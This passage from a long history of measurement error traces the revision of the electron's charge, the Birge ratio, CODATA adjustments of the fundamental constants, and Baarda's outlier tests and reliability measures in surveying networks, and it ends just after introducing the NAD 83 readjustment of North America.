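The value in the last row also affected X-ray physics. Physicists measured X-ray wavelengths by reflecting the rays from crystals, which required knowing the distance between the layers of atoms. They calculated that distance from the crystal's density, its atomic weights and Avogadro's number, which depended on Millikan's oil-drop measurements. Every X-ray wavelength measured this way was therefore about 0.2% too short, but the wavelengths still agreed with one another because they all shared the same scale.

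### The ruled gratings

In the 1920s Arthur Compton and Richard Doan in the United States, and Jean Thibaud in France, found a way to measure X-ray wavelengths without a crystal. They sent the rays at a grazing angle onto a ruled grating, a surface marked with fine parallel lines. The grating spreads out X-rays by wavelength, as it does visible light, and experimenters can measure the distance between its lines in ordinary units of length.

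This let physicists do the crystal calculation in reverse. They reflected X-rays of known wavelength from a crystal to find the spacing of its atoms, and from that the volume of the smallest repeating block. Multiplying this volume by the crystal's density gave the mass of the block, and comparing that mass with the atomic weights gave Avogadro's number. Dividing the Faraday constant by Avogadro's number gave *e*. DuMond recalls that this value was almost 0.6% higher than Millikan's.

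The new route was sensitive to errors in the wavelengths. The volume of the block is the cube of a length, so a wavelength error of only 0.2% would produce the whole discrepancy, and anyone who trusted Millikan could blame the gratings. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists Erik Bäcklin's 1929 result as 1.5988 ± 0.0048 and J. A. Bearden's 1931 result as 1.6031 ± 0.0010, both in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Bäcklin's result was within about one and a half standard errors of Millikan's figure, but Bearden's was 0.0107 above it, more than five times the combined uncertainty of the two.

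Both values stayed in use for several years. Millikan defended his own, arguing that X-rays sample only the surface of a crystal, where the atoms might be spaced differently than inside. The objection was reasonable, because the calculation uses the density of the whole crystal. DuMond, then a junior colleague in Millikan's institute, ruled it out in experiments with V. L. Bollman and others. In 1936 Raymond Birge of Berkeley pointed out the paper on this work to Millikan, who called DuMond to his office and told him that the reasoning was incontrovertible and that he would have to change his own value of *e*.

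Two other kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. By 1935 Bäcklin, Bearden and M. Söderman had published X-ray values between 1.6023 and 1.6030. In 1936 Gunnar Kellström published a new study of the viscosity of air, which put the oil-drop charge at 1.6071 ± 0.0037. The new viscosity offered a cause for the discrepancy, although Kellström's charge is 0.3% too high, while Millikan's was too low by about twice as much. The oil drops did not settle the exact figure. Bäcklin and H. Flemberg published another oil-drop result that year, 1.5850 ± 0.0027, which differs from Kellström's by nearly five times their combined uncertainty.

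The X-ray results established the new value for the electron's charge, and the error in the viscosity of air explained why the old one had been wrong. In 1937 Birge recommended 1.60210 ± 0.00017 (× 10⁻¹⁹ coulomb), which differs from the modern value by less than half its stated uncertainty.

### Birge's survey and his ratio

Birge had published the first broad survey of the constants in 1929. He collected the measurements of each constant, recalculated many of them with consistent values for the others, and combined the results. DuMond credits him as the first to apply least squares to *e*, *m* and *h* together. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, treats this survey as the beginning of the adjustments that physicists still make from the best measurements available at one time.

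Birge's 1929 values were consistent with one another but badly wrong. He gave *e* as 1.591 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, close to Millikan's figure, and Planck's constant as (6.547 ± 0.008) × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, while the modern value is 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴. His errors in *e*, *h* and Avogadro's number were roughly seven, ten and seven times the uncertainties he stated. The three errors were linked because his values for *h* and Avogadro's number both depended on his value for *e*.

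In a 1932 paper on the calculation of errors, Birge described a simple check on stated uncertainties that compares two estimates of the uncertainty of a weighted average. The first, which he called internal consistency, uses only the uncertainties that the experimenters stated. The second, external consistency, uses how far the results scatter about the average. The second estimate divided by the first is now called the Birge ratio. It equals the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the redundancy, and it should be close to 1 if the experimenters judged their uncertainties well.

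Weighted by their stated uncertainties, Millikan's 1.5924 ± 0.0017 and Bearden's 1.6031 ± 0.0010 average 1.6003, with an internal uncertainty of 0.0009. Chi-squared is 29 and the redundancy is 1, so the Birge ratio is 5.4, and the uncertainty judged from the scatter is 0.0047. The ratio clearly shows that the two values conflict, but it is the same whichever is wrong. The average is also a poor estimate, further from the truth than Bearden's result alone, because it combines his fairly good value with Millikan's bad one.

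### Cohen and DuMond

In 1940 DuMond drew the experiments as lines on a chart whose sides spanned half a per cent either way. The lines crossed all over the chart, and each crossing gave a different set of constants. He did not calculate best values from such inconsistent data. By 1947 the results agreed much better, and he and E. Richard Cohen made a least-squares adjustment. They made further adjustments as new experiments, many using magnetic fields and radio frequencies, reduced the uncertainties.

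About 1950 they realised that the usual textbook procedure was wrong for much of their data, because different results often depended on a shared measurement. Suppose two experimenters each multiply their own reading by the same voltage, and both readings and the voltage have independent errors of 3 parts in a million. Each result then has an error of 4.2 parts in a million. A physicist who treats the results as independent and averages them will report an error of 3.0, but the correct figure is 3.7, because averaging does not reduce the error in the voltage. DuMond complained that surprisingly few experimenters knew this.

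They also looked for the bad measurements by repeating the adjustment with different selections of data. One adjustment could take more than a week on a desk calculator. By the 1960s a computer did it in about a second, so they could try several hundred combinations to see which were most consistent.

One error in their 1955 adjustment came from the theory. The electron's magnetism is slightly stronger than the simplest theory predicts, and physicists calculate the difference as a series of ever smaller terms. The published coefficient of the second term was −2.973, but the correct value is −0.328, and the difference changes the predicted strength by about 14 parts in a million. An adjustment treats such a formula as exact, so more accurate measurements would not correct it, just as they would not help a surveyor who had used the wrong equation for an angle.

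### The Josephson effect

Cohen and DuMond's next set of values, published in 1963, included the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electric force between charged particles. They gave its inverse as 137.0388 ± 0.0006. They based this value mainly on one experiment, which measured a small gap between energy levels in deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

In 1969 Barry Taylor, William Parker and Donald Langenberg published a new adjustment that grew out of their work on the Josephson effect. The effect occurs when a very thin barrier separates two superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Microwaves of frequency *f* produce voltage steps of size *hf*/2*e* across the barrier. Physicists can measure frequency extremely accurately, so the effect gives 2*e*/*h* as accurately as they know the volt. Unlike the older routes to the fine-structure constant, it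 does not depend on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Taylor, Parker and Langenberg combined it with other precise results and got 137.03602 ± 0.00021 for the constant's inverse. The recommended value had moved by 20 parts in a million, more than four times the combined uncertainty of the old and new values. The modern figure, 137.035999, agrees with the 1969 value.

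In 1973 a task group of CODATA, the international committee on scientific data, produced the first adjustment with official international backing, as Rothenberg (1974) reports in *Table of fundamental constants is updated*. Cohen and Taylor (1973), in *The 1973 Least-Squares Adjustment of the Fundamental Constants*, solved for the constants once without the data that needed quantum electrodynamics and once with all the data. An adjustment that relies on a theory cannot be used to test it, so the first solution gave them a result to compare with the second. They treated a quantity as exact if its uncertainty was at least three times smaller than those of the quantities it appeared with, much as the Indian survey had treated its bases.

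Cohen and Taylor also had to express the measurements in the same volt, because each national laboratory kept its own in a set of standard cells. In 1972 the British laboratory's value for 2*e*/*h* was 1.15 parts in a million higher than the American one. Cohen and Taylor could also compare the two volts using temperature-controlled cells that the laboratories had sent each other. In that comparison the British volt was larger by 1.07 parts in a million, with an uncertainty of 0.14, which accounts for the difference in 2*e*/*h*.

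This was a good closure check, but it could only compare the laboratories with each other, so it could not detect an error they shared. Most of them had corrected their volts in 1969, by 6 to 16 parts in a million, to bring them closer to the true unit. The corrected volts mostly agreed to within about one part in a million, but by the 1986 figures the shared volt was still 7.6 parts in a million too small.

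### From 1973 to 1986

The next official adjustment, thirteen years later, had uncertainties mostly about a tenth as large. Several of the 1973 values differed from the new ones by much more than the uncertainties stated in 1973.

| Constant | 1973 value | 1986 value | Change (parts per million) | Change ÷ 1973 uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* (10⁻¹⁹ C) | 1.6021892 ± 0.0000046 | 1.60217733 | −7.4 | 2.6 |
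| *h* (10⁻³⁴ J s) | 6.626176 ± 0.000036 | 6.6260755 | −15.2 | 2.8 |
| Avogadro's number (10²³) | 6.022045 ± 0.000031 | 6.0221367 | +15.2 | 3.0 |
| Faraday constant (C/mol) | 96,484.56 ± 0.27 | 96,485.309 | +7.8 | 2.8 |
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137.03604 ± 0.00011 | 137.0359895 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

If the 1973 uncertainties had been right and the errors had followed the bell curve, a change of more than 2.6 uncertainties would have happened about one time in a hundred. The four such changes in this short list are almost exactly in the ratio −1 to −2 to +2 to +1, the pattern that one shared error would produce, so they are less alarming than four separate errors would be. The fine-structure constant hardly changed because it depends on *e*²/*h*, and the change in *e*, counted twice, nearly cancels the change in *h*.

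The shared error was in the size of the volt. In *The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, Cohen and Taylor (1987) trace it to their own decision in 1973 to discard two measurements of the Faraday constant that seemed to conflict with the other data. If they had kept the measurements, the large changes would not have happened, and they admit that the conflict looked fairly mild in retrospect.

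The observations in the 1986 adjustment also conflicted considerably at first. Cohen and Taylor (1987) report in *Fundamental Physical Constants* that the first solution used 35 observations and had a chi-squared of 106.6. With five unknowns the redundancy is 30, so the Birge ratio was 1.89. They kept 22 observations and discarded the rest, which this time they thought were either too discrepant to be right or too weak to matter.

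A Birge ratio near 1 after such a selection is weaker evidence than one obtained with all the data, because the analysts have removed the results that would have raised it. Later measurements are a better test. Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, found that new experiments would make the uncertainties of the 1986 values five to seven times smaller and shift the values by less than twice their 1986 uncertainties. The 1986 set was much better than its predecessor by this test.

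### Overconfidence

Physicists knew that published uncertainties were often too small. In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (*Physics Today*, 1961), W. J. Youden, a statistician who advised the US National Bureau of Standards, wrote that a laboratory often bases its uncertainty on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. He added that when a second laboratory measures the same constant, the two results almost always differ by a large multiple of the stated errors. The remeasurement of Picard's base in 1740 had shown the same pattern.

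Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, tested this on the historical record by comparing past measurements and recommended values, with their stated uncertainties, to later, more accurate values. They calculated two indices. The interquartile index is the share of cases in which the better value falls within about 0.67 standard errors of the old one, which should be 50%. The surprise index is the share in which the better value is more than 2.3 standard errors away, which should be 2%.

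The stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Henrion and Fischhoff compared this bias with the results of psychology experiments in which people give ranges for unknown quantities. Typically, 20 to 45% of the true values fall outside ranges that people are 98% sure of. Physicists have more data than the people in these experiments, but they still have to judge how large an unnoticed fault in their apparatus might be, and that judgment is partly opinion.

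The five constants in the table above have a surprise index of 80% and an interquartile index of 20%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because four of the five changes come from one mistake about the volt. Any count of surprises among constants calculated from one another needs the same caution. Separate measurements of a single constant are less affected, although they are not always independent either.

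The speed of light is an example. *Escape from Zanzibar*, a paper on the philosophy of measurement, reports that values obtained between 1935 and 1941 agreed closely on a figure 17 km/s below the modern one. Birge's 1941 review gave an uncertainty of only 4 km/s. Cohen and DuMond called this tendency to agree "intellectual phase locking". Experimenters look hard for mistakes when they get an unexpected answer and stop looking when they get the expected one, so errors that happen to produce agreement survive. The charge of the electron is a less convincing example, although Richard Feynman made it famous in 1974 by telling students that results after Millikan's had risen slowly. In SciPython's list, the value had reached 1.603 × 10⁻¹⁹ C by 1931, as soon as experimenters had a different method.

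One answer is to state larger uncertainties. Grégis asks whether physicists should prefer safe uncertainties to precise ones, and describes their disagreement about it. Someone using a constant in a calculation is better off with a safe uncertainty. But if Millikan had put his uncertainty at 0.6%, the X-ray results would have agreed with his, and physicists would have had much less reason to measure the viscosity of air again.

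## Finding the bad measurement, from 1967 onwards

Cohen and DuMond looked for bad measurements by repeating the whole adjustment with different selections of data. Surveyors rarely had the computing time for that, so they checked their loops and triangles, looked at the residuals after the adjustment, and went back to the field notes if something seemed wrong. In 1967 and 1968, Willem Baarda, a geodesist at Delft in the Netherlands, published a more systematic method that tests every measurement after a single adjustment. Surveyors can also use it to work out, before going into the field, how large a mistake the test is likely to miss.

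### How an adjustment hides a mistake

The four stations A, B, C and D again have five measured height differences, each with a standard error of 1 cm, and only A is held fixed. Suppose the surveyor records the rise from B to C as 5.10 m instead of the correct 5.00 m.

| Line | Residual before the mistake (cm) | Residual after it (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1.00 | −2.75 |
| B to C (10 cm too large) | +1.00 | −2.75 |
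| C to D | +1.00 | −0.25 |
| D to A | +1.00 | −0.25 |
| A to C | 0.00 | +2.50 |

The mistake is 10 cm, but no residual is larger than 2.75 cm. The sound line A–B has the same residual as the bad line, B–C, and the residual of the sound line A–C is nearly as large. This happens because least squares penalises one large residual more than several moderate ones. If the other four lines were perfect, leaving the whole 10 cm on B–C would give a sum of squares of 100 cm², while spreading it over the network would give 37.5 cm².

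Unequal weights can put the largest residual on the wrong line. Only two lines meet at station B, and the adjustment divides their combined correction in proportion to their variances. If the surveyor had given A–B a standard error of 2 cm and B–C a standard error of 1 cm, the residual of A–B would be four times as large as that of B–C, even though the mistake is in B–C.

### Redundancy numbers

Geodesists describe how well the rest of a network checks one measurement by its redundancy number, *r*. When the errors of the measurements are independent,

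*r* = 1 − (variance of the adjusted value ÷ variance of the measured value)

The measured difference between A and B has a variance of 100 mm², and the adjusted difference has a variance of 62.5 mm², so *r* is 3/8. The other three sides have the same *r*. The diagonal A–C has an adjusted variance of 50 mm², so its *r* is 1/2.

The redundancy number is also the fraction of a measurement's error that appears in its own residual. The 10 cm mistake in B–C changed that line's residual by 3.75 cm, or 3/8 of the mistake. The other 6.25 cm went into the heights and doesn't show in that residual.

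The redundancy numbers of all the measurements add up to the redundancy of the network. Here, four measurements at 3/8 and one at 1/2 add up to 2. So the only way to check every line better is to measure more lines. According to Kavouras's 1982 thesis, *On the Detection of Outliers and the Determination of Reliability*, the average *r* in most geodetic networks is about 0.5, but individual values vary a good deal. In a precise network that he analysed at a dam in Luxembourg, they ran from 0.28 to 0.67.

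If *r* is 0, the network does not check the measurement at all, as when a single line connects D to a fifth station, E, that is in no loop. If *r* is 1, the whole error appears in the residual, as with a line between two stations whose heights the surveyor holds fixed.

### Baarda's tests

Baarda's method starts with an overall test, which compares chi-squared with the largest value that sound measurements would plausibly produce. With the mistake in B–C, chi-squared is 21.5 and the redundancy is 2. Sound measurements would produce a value that large only about twice in 100,000 adjustments. So something is wrong, possibly a misread staff. The other causes Kavouras lists are standard errors that are too optimistic and a formula that describes the measurements wrongly.

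The surveyor then tests each measurement, a procedure Baarda called data snooping. The standard error of a residual is σ√*r*, where σ is the standard error of the measurement. The surveyor divides each residual by its standard error and flags the measurement if the result is above 3.29 or below −3.29. A sound measurement fails this test once in a thousand times if its errors follow the bell curve.

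Dividing by √*r* matters because a poorly checked measurement always has a small residual. When σ is 1 cm, a residual of 2 cm is unremarkable if *r* is 1, but it is 6.3 times its standard error if *r* is 0.1. In the example, the two lines at B score 4.5 and the diagonal scores 3.5, so all three fail, although only one contains a mistake. The remedy is to remove only the highest-scoring line and adjust again.

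The test also has a known sensitivity. A bias (a constant error in one measurement) of size ∇ changes that measurement's residual by *r*∇, which is ∇√*r* ÷ σ standard errors. Random scatter then moves the score up or down. For the score to exceed 3.29 four times out of five, the bias has to move it by 3.29 + 0.84 = 4.13, because a normally distributed error falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average one time in five. The smallest bias that the test detects with 80% probability is therefore

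∇ = 4.13 × σ ÷ √*r*

This limit is 4.13 × 1 cm ÷ √(3/8), or 6.7 cm, for the four sides and 5.8 cm for the diagonal. A 5 cm mistake on one of the sides would pass the test more often than not. With the typical *r* of 0.5, the limit is 5.8 standard errors in any network. The line to E has *r* = 0, so its limit is infinite.

The 3.29 and the 80% are Baarda's choices, which are the usual ones, but others are possible. Flagging measurements at 1.96 lowers the detectable bias to 2.80 × σ ÷ √*r*, but it also flags one sound measurement in twenty. Even at 3.29, which flags one in a thousand, about a thousand sound measurements would fail in a network of a million, and anyone who adjusts a whole continent at once has to allow for that. Kavouras therefore recommends that programs only flag a measurement, and that nobody reject it without first looking for a reason.

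Baarda linked the overall test to the individual tests so that both detect the same bias with the same probability. The false-alarm rate of the overall test therefore rises with the redundancy. At a redundancy of 10 it is about 4%, compared with 0.1% for each individual test. Kavouras still warns against skipping data snooping when the overall test passes. In his example, one direction is read six times, with a standard error of 1 arcsecond per reading. Five readings lie between 19.5 and 21.5 arcseconds, and the sixth is 16.5. Chi-squared is 14.3, above the 5% limit of 11.05, so the overall test fails. He then adds five readings equal to the average. Chi-squared stays at 14.3, but the limit rises to 18.3, so the overall test passes. The individual test, however, rejects the reading of 16.5, with a score of 3.33 against a limit of 3.14.

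All of this assumes that the surveyor knows σ. If he does not, he can estimate it from the residuals. Allen Pope proposed this variant of the test in 1976. But a mistake inflates the estimate used to judge it. In the example with the 10 cm mistake, the estimated standard error is 3.3 cm instead of 1 cm, and the score of B–C falls from 4.5 to 1.37. With a redundancy of 2, the score can never exceed √2, or 1.41, so a mistake of 10 m would score hardly higher than one of 10 cm.

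### What an undetected bias does to the results

A bias just too small to detect stays in the data and can shift the computed heights. The surveyor adds the smallest detectable bias to one measurement at a time and works out how far the heights move. Baarda called this effect on the heights external reliability, and used internal reliability for the smallest detectable biases themselves.

| Line | *r* | Smallest detectable bias (cm) | Height that moves most | Movement (cm) |
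|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3/8 | 6.7 | B | 4.2 |
| B to C | 3/8 | 6.7 | B | 2.5 |
| C to D | 3/8 | 6.7 | D | 2.5 |
| D to A | 3/8 | 6.7 | D | 4.2 |
| A to C | 1/2 | 5.8 | C | 2.9 |

The adjustment gives B a standard error of 0.8 cm, but a mistake in A–B that has a one-in-five chance of passing the test can move B by 4.2 cm. The standard error is correct for random errors but does not cover mistakes, so quoting both figures is more honest. Neither figure depends on the measured values, so a surveyor can improve both at the planning stage by adding lines where *r* is low.

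### Detecting a mistake without locating it

When the mistake is in B–C, the surveyor cannot tell which of the two lines at B is wrong, because their scores are identical. Station B has no other lines, so every loop that contains one of the two also contains the other, and equal errors in either have the same effect on the misclosures. If he removes B–C, the remaining lines fit well and B comes out at 10.00 m. If he removes the sound line A–B, the remaining lines fit equally well, but B comes out at 9.93 m, which is 8 cm too low.

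By Baarda's formula, the test will flag a bias of 6.7 cm in B–C 80% of the time. The surveyor then has to guess between two lines, so he removes the right one at most 40% of the time. A sixth line, from B to D, would break the tie. Every line would then have *r* = 1/2, and a 10 cm mistake in B–C would add 5 cm to that line's residual, 2.5 cm to the residuals of the four lines that share a station with it, and nothing to the residual of A–D. With a bias of 5.8 cm, the new detection limit, the biased line would have the highest score, and that score would exceed 3.29, about 77% of the time.

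Imparato, Teunissen and Tiberius (2018), in *Minimal Detectable and Identifiable Biases for quality control*, distinguish the smallest bias a procedure can detect from the smallest it can identify, meaning attribute to the right measurement. The two are equal if only one measurement could be bad. If many could be, detection becomes easier because any of the tests can flag a bias, but identification becomes harder because another measurement may score higher than the bad one. Baarda's formula then gives an upper limit on the smallest detectable bias but underestimates the smallest identifiable one.

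The scores of neighbouring measurements depend on one another, so geodesists have no simple formula for the identifiable bias and use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer generates random errors for every measurement, adds a bias to one of them, runs the test and records whether the test identified the right measurement, missed the bias or removed a sound measurement. The proportion of each outcome over many thousands of runs estimates its probability. Imparato and colleagues use such simulations to calculate the identifiable biases.

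Rofatto, Matsuoka and colleagues (2018), in *A half-century of Baarda's concept of reliability*, report results of this kind for two suspects, with the bias large enough for the procedure to succeed 80% of the time. When the two scores are almost perfectly correlated, nearly all the failures are wrong exclusions, in which the surveyor removes a sound measurement and keeps the bad one. The bias also has to be larger to reach the same success rate. The simulations with many suspects give similar results, and they show that the required bias grows with the number of measurements. The analyst sets the 80% target, and when scores are highly correlated, the procedure may reach it only for very large mistakes.

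Excluding a sound measurement by mistake is in one respect worse than missing a bad one, because the surveyor believes the problem is solved and the rerun adjustment will usually look better than before.

### A wrong anchor

So far A has been the only anchor, and its height has been correct. Suppose instead that the published height of A is 0.50 m too high. Every computed height is then also 0.50 m too high, and no residual changes, as at Chifley Dam.

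Suppose that A is correct and the surveyor also holds C fixed, at a published height that is 0.50 m too high. B's height is the average of the heights implied by A, 10.00 m, and by C, 15.52 − 5.00 = 10.52 m, which is 10.26 m. D's height is halfway between 12.04 m and 12.52 m, at 12.28 m.

| Station | Only A fixed (m) | A and C fixed, C too high (m) | Shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10.01 | 10.26 | +0.25 |
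| C | 15.02 | 15.52 | +0.50 |
| D | 12.03 | 12.28 | +0.25 |

| Line | Residual with only A fixed (m) | Residual with A and C fixed (m) | Score with A and C fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.01 | +0.26 | 37 |
| B to C | +0.01 | +0.26 | 37 |
| C to D | +0.01 | −0.24 | 34 |
| D to A | +0.01 | −0.24 | 34 |
| A to C | 0.00 | +0.50 | 50 |

Chi-squared is now about 5,000 with a redundancy of 3, so the network clearly fails the overall test. But the largest residual is on the line from A to C, which is a good measurement. Both ends of that line are fixed, so its redundancy number is 1 and the whole disagreement between the anchors appears in its residual.

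A surveyor who applies data snooping mechanically will remove A–C first. This changes no other residual, because B and D already took their heights from the two fixed stations. He then removes one of the two lines at B, which have equal scores, and then one of the two at D. Two measurements remain, so the redundancy and all the residuals are zero. He has removed three sound measurements, and C is still 0.50 m too high. Data snooping cannot reject C's height, because a height held fixed has no residual to test.

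The same mechanism explains why American surveyors before the 1970s saw large, regular residuals when they forced accurate new surveys to fit between official stations whose positions were wrong.

### Testing the anchors

The remedy Teunissen recommends is to run a minimally constrained adjustment first and test the anchors afterwards. With only A fixed, chi-squared is 4 for a redundancy of 2, and no line scores higher than 1.6. The surveyor can therefore trust the five lines before looking at any other published height.

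He then compares the published height of C with the network's. The network puts C 15.02 m above A, with a standard error of 0.7 cm, while the published heights differ by 15.52 m. Since the lines have already passed, the fault probably lies with the anchors. If each published height has a standard error of 1 cm, the difference between the published and measured values has a standard error of √(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.6 cm. At Baarda's usual rates, the detection limit for an error in either anchor is then about 6.5 cm.

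According to Teunissen, a surveyor testing the anchors should treat their heights as measurements with errors, so that they can have residuals. Holding them fixed in the test would assume that they are correct, which is what he wants to check. When he computes the final heights, he usually does hold the anchors fixed, because users do not want published values to change every time somebody connects a new survey.

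With two anchors, the surveyor knows that they conflict but cannot tell which is wrong. Either C is 0.50 m too high or A is 0.50 m too low, and both explanations fit the network equally well. A third anchor can show which is wrong. Suppose D has a published height of 12.03 m.

| Pair | Difference in the network (m) | Difference in the published heights (m) | Disagreement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | +15.02 | +15.52 | +0.50 |
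| A to D | +12.03 | +12.03 | 0.00 |
| C to D | −2.99 | −3.49 | −0.50 |

Both disagreements involve C, so C is probably the bad anchor. This assumes that the anchors' errors are independent. If the heights of A and D came from the same old survey and that survey was 0.50 m too low, the table would look exactly the same and C would be the only correct anchor. The surveyor needs another anchor whose height comes from a different source, just as Roy needed a French chain that started from a different base.

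### Several mistakes at once

Data snooping assumes that at most one measurement is bad, but in practice surveyors remove the measurement with the highest score, adjust again, and repeat until no score exceeds the limit. Kok, in *On Data Snooping and Multiple Outlier Testing*, written at the US National Geodetic Survey, describes such a procedure and gives a computer routine for it. He calls it heuristic, meaning a sensible rule with no proof that it finds the right answer. Rofatto and colleagues agree, pointing out that the detectable and identifiable biases apply to a single round of testing, so only simulation can give the success rate of the repeated procedure.

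Kavouras shows how the procedure can go wrong, using the network at the dam in Luxembourg. The network had six stations, 27 measured directions and a redundancy of 13. He simulated an instrument set up 1 mm off the mark at station 3, which changed three of the four directions observed there by 2.0 to 5.4 arcseconds.

The direction from station 3 to station 1, which had the largest error, scored 4.75. The direction from 1 to 3 was sound but scored 4.30 because it measured the same line from the other end. No other direction exceeded 3.29. After Kavouras removed the direction from 3 to 1 and adjusted again, every remaining score was acceptable. But two bad directions remained, and the largest coordinate error had fallen only from 0.6 to 0.5 mm. When he moved the instrument 1.5 mm from the mark, removing the worst direction reduced the largest coordinate error only from 0.8 to 0.7 mm.

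A surveyor can also test a group of measurements together. Kavouras removed all four directions observed at station 3, on the hypothesis that the instrument had been off its mark. Chi-squared fell from 36.8 to 11.5, below the limit of 18.3, so the hypothesis passes. But he notes that another hypothesis would also pass, that the air had bent the line of sight between stations 1 and 3. Someone who supposed this would remove the two directions along that line, discarding a sound direction and keeping two bad ones. The test cannot show which explanation is right, but someone who was there and knows how the observer set up the instrument may be able to tell.

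The number of possible explanations rises quickly when more than one measurement may be bad. With 27 measurements, there are 27 possibilities for a single bad one, 351 for a pair and 2,925 for a group of three. A method by Rüdiger Lehmann and Michael Lösler, which Rofatto and colleagues describe, tests all the groups up to a chosen size and picks the one whose test result would be least likely if every measurement were sound. In numerical experiments, this method sometimes gave different answers from the one-at-a-time procedure, but the experiments did not establish which is better.

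Redundancy limits all such searches. Klein (2017), who studies a sequential test for several outliers, notes that the surveyor has to set the maximum number of suspects according to the network's redundancy. The four-station example has a redundancy of 2, so if two lines are removed and the stations stay connected, no checks remain. Eight of the ten possible pairs can be removed this way, and treating any of the eight as the bad measurements explains the data perfectly.

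### Robust estimation

Robust estimation instead changes the adjustment so that a few bad measurements have little influence on it. One way is to minimise the sum of the absolute residuals, as Boscovich did, rather than the sum of their squares. Another is to adjust by least squares, reduce the weight of every measurement with a large residual, and repeat until the results barely change.

Suppose the surveyor has added the sixth line, from B to D, and all the lines are perfect except B–C, which is 10 cm too large. Least squares moves B and C by 2.5 cm each, leaving residuals of 5 cm on B–C and 2.5 cm on each of four other lines, which add up to 15 cm in absolute terms. If the heights stay at their true values, the only residual is the 10 cm on B–C. Minimising the sum of absolute residuals therefore gives the correct heights and puts the entire mistake on B–C.

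Data snooping also finds the correct heights, in two steps. B–C scores 7.1 and its neighbours 3.5, so the surveyor removes B–C and adjusts the network again. Neither method works if two of the three lines at B are wrong in the same way. If the lines from A and C both put B 10 cm too high, both methods will identify the correct line from D as the bad one.

The literature does not settle whether robust estimation or least squares followed by data snooping is better in general. According to *Robust Testing Procedure for Detection of Multiple Blunders*, ordinary least squares tends to smooth a blunder into the good observations, and a robust procedure greatly improves detection. *Blunder Detection and Data Snooping in LS and Robust Adjustments* concludes nearly the opposite, that iterated data snooping after least squares is at least as effective as any other method and can do much better than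 minimising absolute residuals. Both rely on worked examples, whose results depend on the network and on where the blunders are.

Robust methods also lack a clear connection with measures such as the smallest detectable bias, according to *On evaluation of different methods for quality control of correlated observations* (2015). A surveyor who uses least squares and data snooping can tell a client that a mistake of more than 6.7 cm in a certain line would probably have been detected. For a robust adjustment, he has no comparably simple formula and would have to estimate the figure by simulation.

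The same idea applies to the anchors. If the surveyor fits the free network to the published heights of A, C and D, the shifts needed to match them are 0, 0.50 and 0 m. Equal-weight least squares gives the average, 0.17 m, so the wrong height at C raises every station by 17 cm. The sum of absolute differences is smallest at the median, which is 0, so the wrong anchor has no effect. If he has only A and C, every shift between 0 and 0.50 m gives the same sum, so the robust method does not determine the shift. If A and D share an error, the median will have the same error.

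## Readjusting North America with satellite data, 1974 to 2026

Baarda's tests require all the measurements to be in one adjustment, each with a realistic standard error. Nobody had done this for North America in July 1974, when the US National Geodetic Survey (NGS), successor to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, began to readjust the continent. Its paper records were in about 5,000 folders and went back 150 years. The official positions, the North American Datum of 1927 (NAD 27), were distorted because for decades the agency had fitted new surveys between old positions that it held fixed. The readjustment took 12 years and more than 300 people, and produced the North American Datum of 1983 (NAD 83), which is still the official US datum.

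### Layers or a single adjustment

The agency could build on the Transcontinental Traverse, a set of large loops 22,000 km long in all, which its field parties and military mapping teams measured between 1961 and 1976. They measured every distance and direction twice, on different nights and with different instruments. On some lines an aeroplane flew along the line of sight to record the weather, which affects the speed of light in air. Schwarz puts the accuracy of the traverse at about one part in a million.

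Some geodesists wanted to adjust the traverse first and hold it fixed, then fit the first-order triangulation to it, and then fit the second-order surveys to the first-order ones. In 1973 a federal task force also recommended working in levels, because it wanted the job done in five years. The alternative was to put all the measurements into one calculation, each with its own weight.

How much harm the levels do depends on how much better each one is than the next. If the upper survey is *k* times as accurate as the lower one, the rule used earlier for a new chain across an old loop gives the upper survey a share of any discrepancy equal to

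1 ÷ (1 + *k*²)

The upper survey's correct share is 1% when *k* is 10, so holding that survey fixed hardly matters. The share rises to 10% when *k* is 3 and to half when the surveys are equally good. The traverse may well have been accurate enough to hold fixed. But NGS assigned standard errors of 0.60 arcseconds to first-order directions and 0.70 to second-order directions, so between those levels *k* was only about 1.2 and the correct share about 42%. NGS chose the single adjustment.

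Its staff also disagreed about which measurements to include. Some argued that the poorer ones would contaminate the good ones. This should not happen if the weights are correct. Combining two measurements with standard errors of 1 cm and 3 cm gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.95 cm, slightly better than the first measurement alone. But if the surveyor wrongly believes that both have a standard error of 1 cm and takes the plain average, the result has a standard error of 1.6 cm, which is worse than the first measurement alone.

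The agency also had practical reasons for keeping everything. Most of the projects mixed precise and less precise work, and removing the precise part often left measurements that could not be used on their own. Nobody could promise that the agency would return to those measurements once it had the main solution. Canada and Mexico included only their main networks, so more than 95% of the stations were in the United States.

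### Realistic weights

Using all the data made the weights important, and the uncertainties in the files were often too small. Observers find the bearing of a line by sighting Polaris, usually 16 times in a night. The scatter of these sightings suggested an error of about 0.3 arcseconds in the result. NGS compared bearings of the same lines measured on different nights and found a random error of 1.7 arcseconds in each sighting, plus an error of 1.4 arcseconds shared by all the sightings in a night. Sixteen sightings reduce the random part to 0.4 arcseconds but leave the shared part unchanged, so the total is about 1.5 arcseconds, and a hundred sightings would reduce it only to 1.4.

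Most of the common error came from the observer's personal equation, the same habitual bias that had misled French surveyors in Algeria. NGS therefore assigned a bearing an error of 1.1 arcseconds if two people had observed it on different nights, and 1.4 if one person had observed it on both nights. The figure of 0.3 would have given a bearing observed by two people about 13 times the weight it deserved.

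Some state highway departments had not calibrated their electronic distance meters properly, and the distances they measured differed from NGS's by up to 10 parts in a million. Vidal Ashkenazi, a visiting scientist, suggested treating the scale error of each instrument as another unknown. NGS did this for 30 instruments, and many of the corrections were significantly different from zero. NGS could solve for these corrections because other instruments had measured the same parts of the country.

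### Helmert blocking

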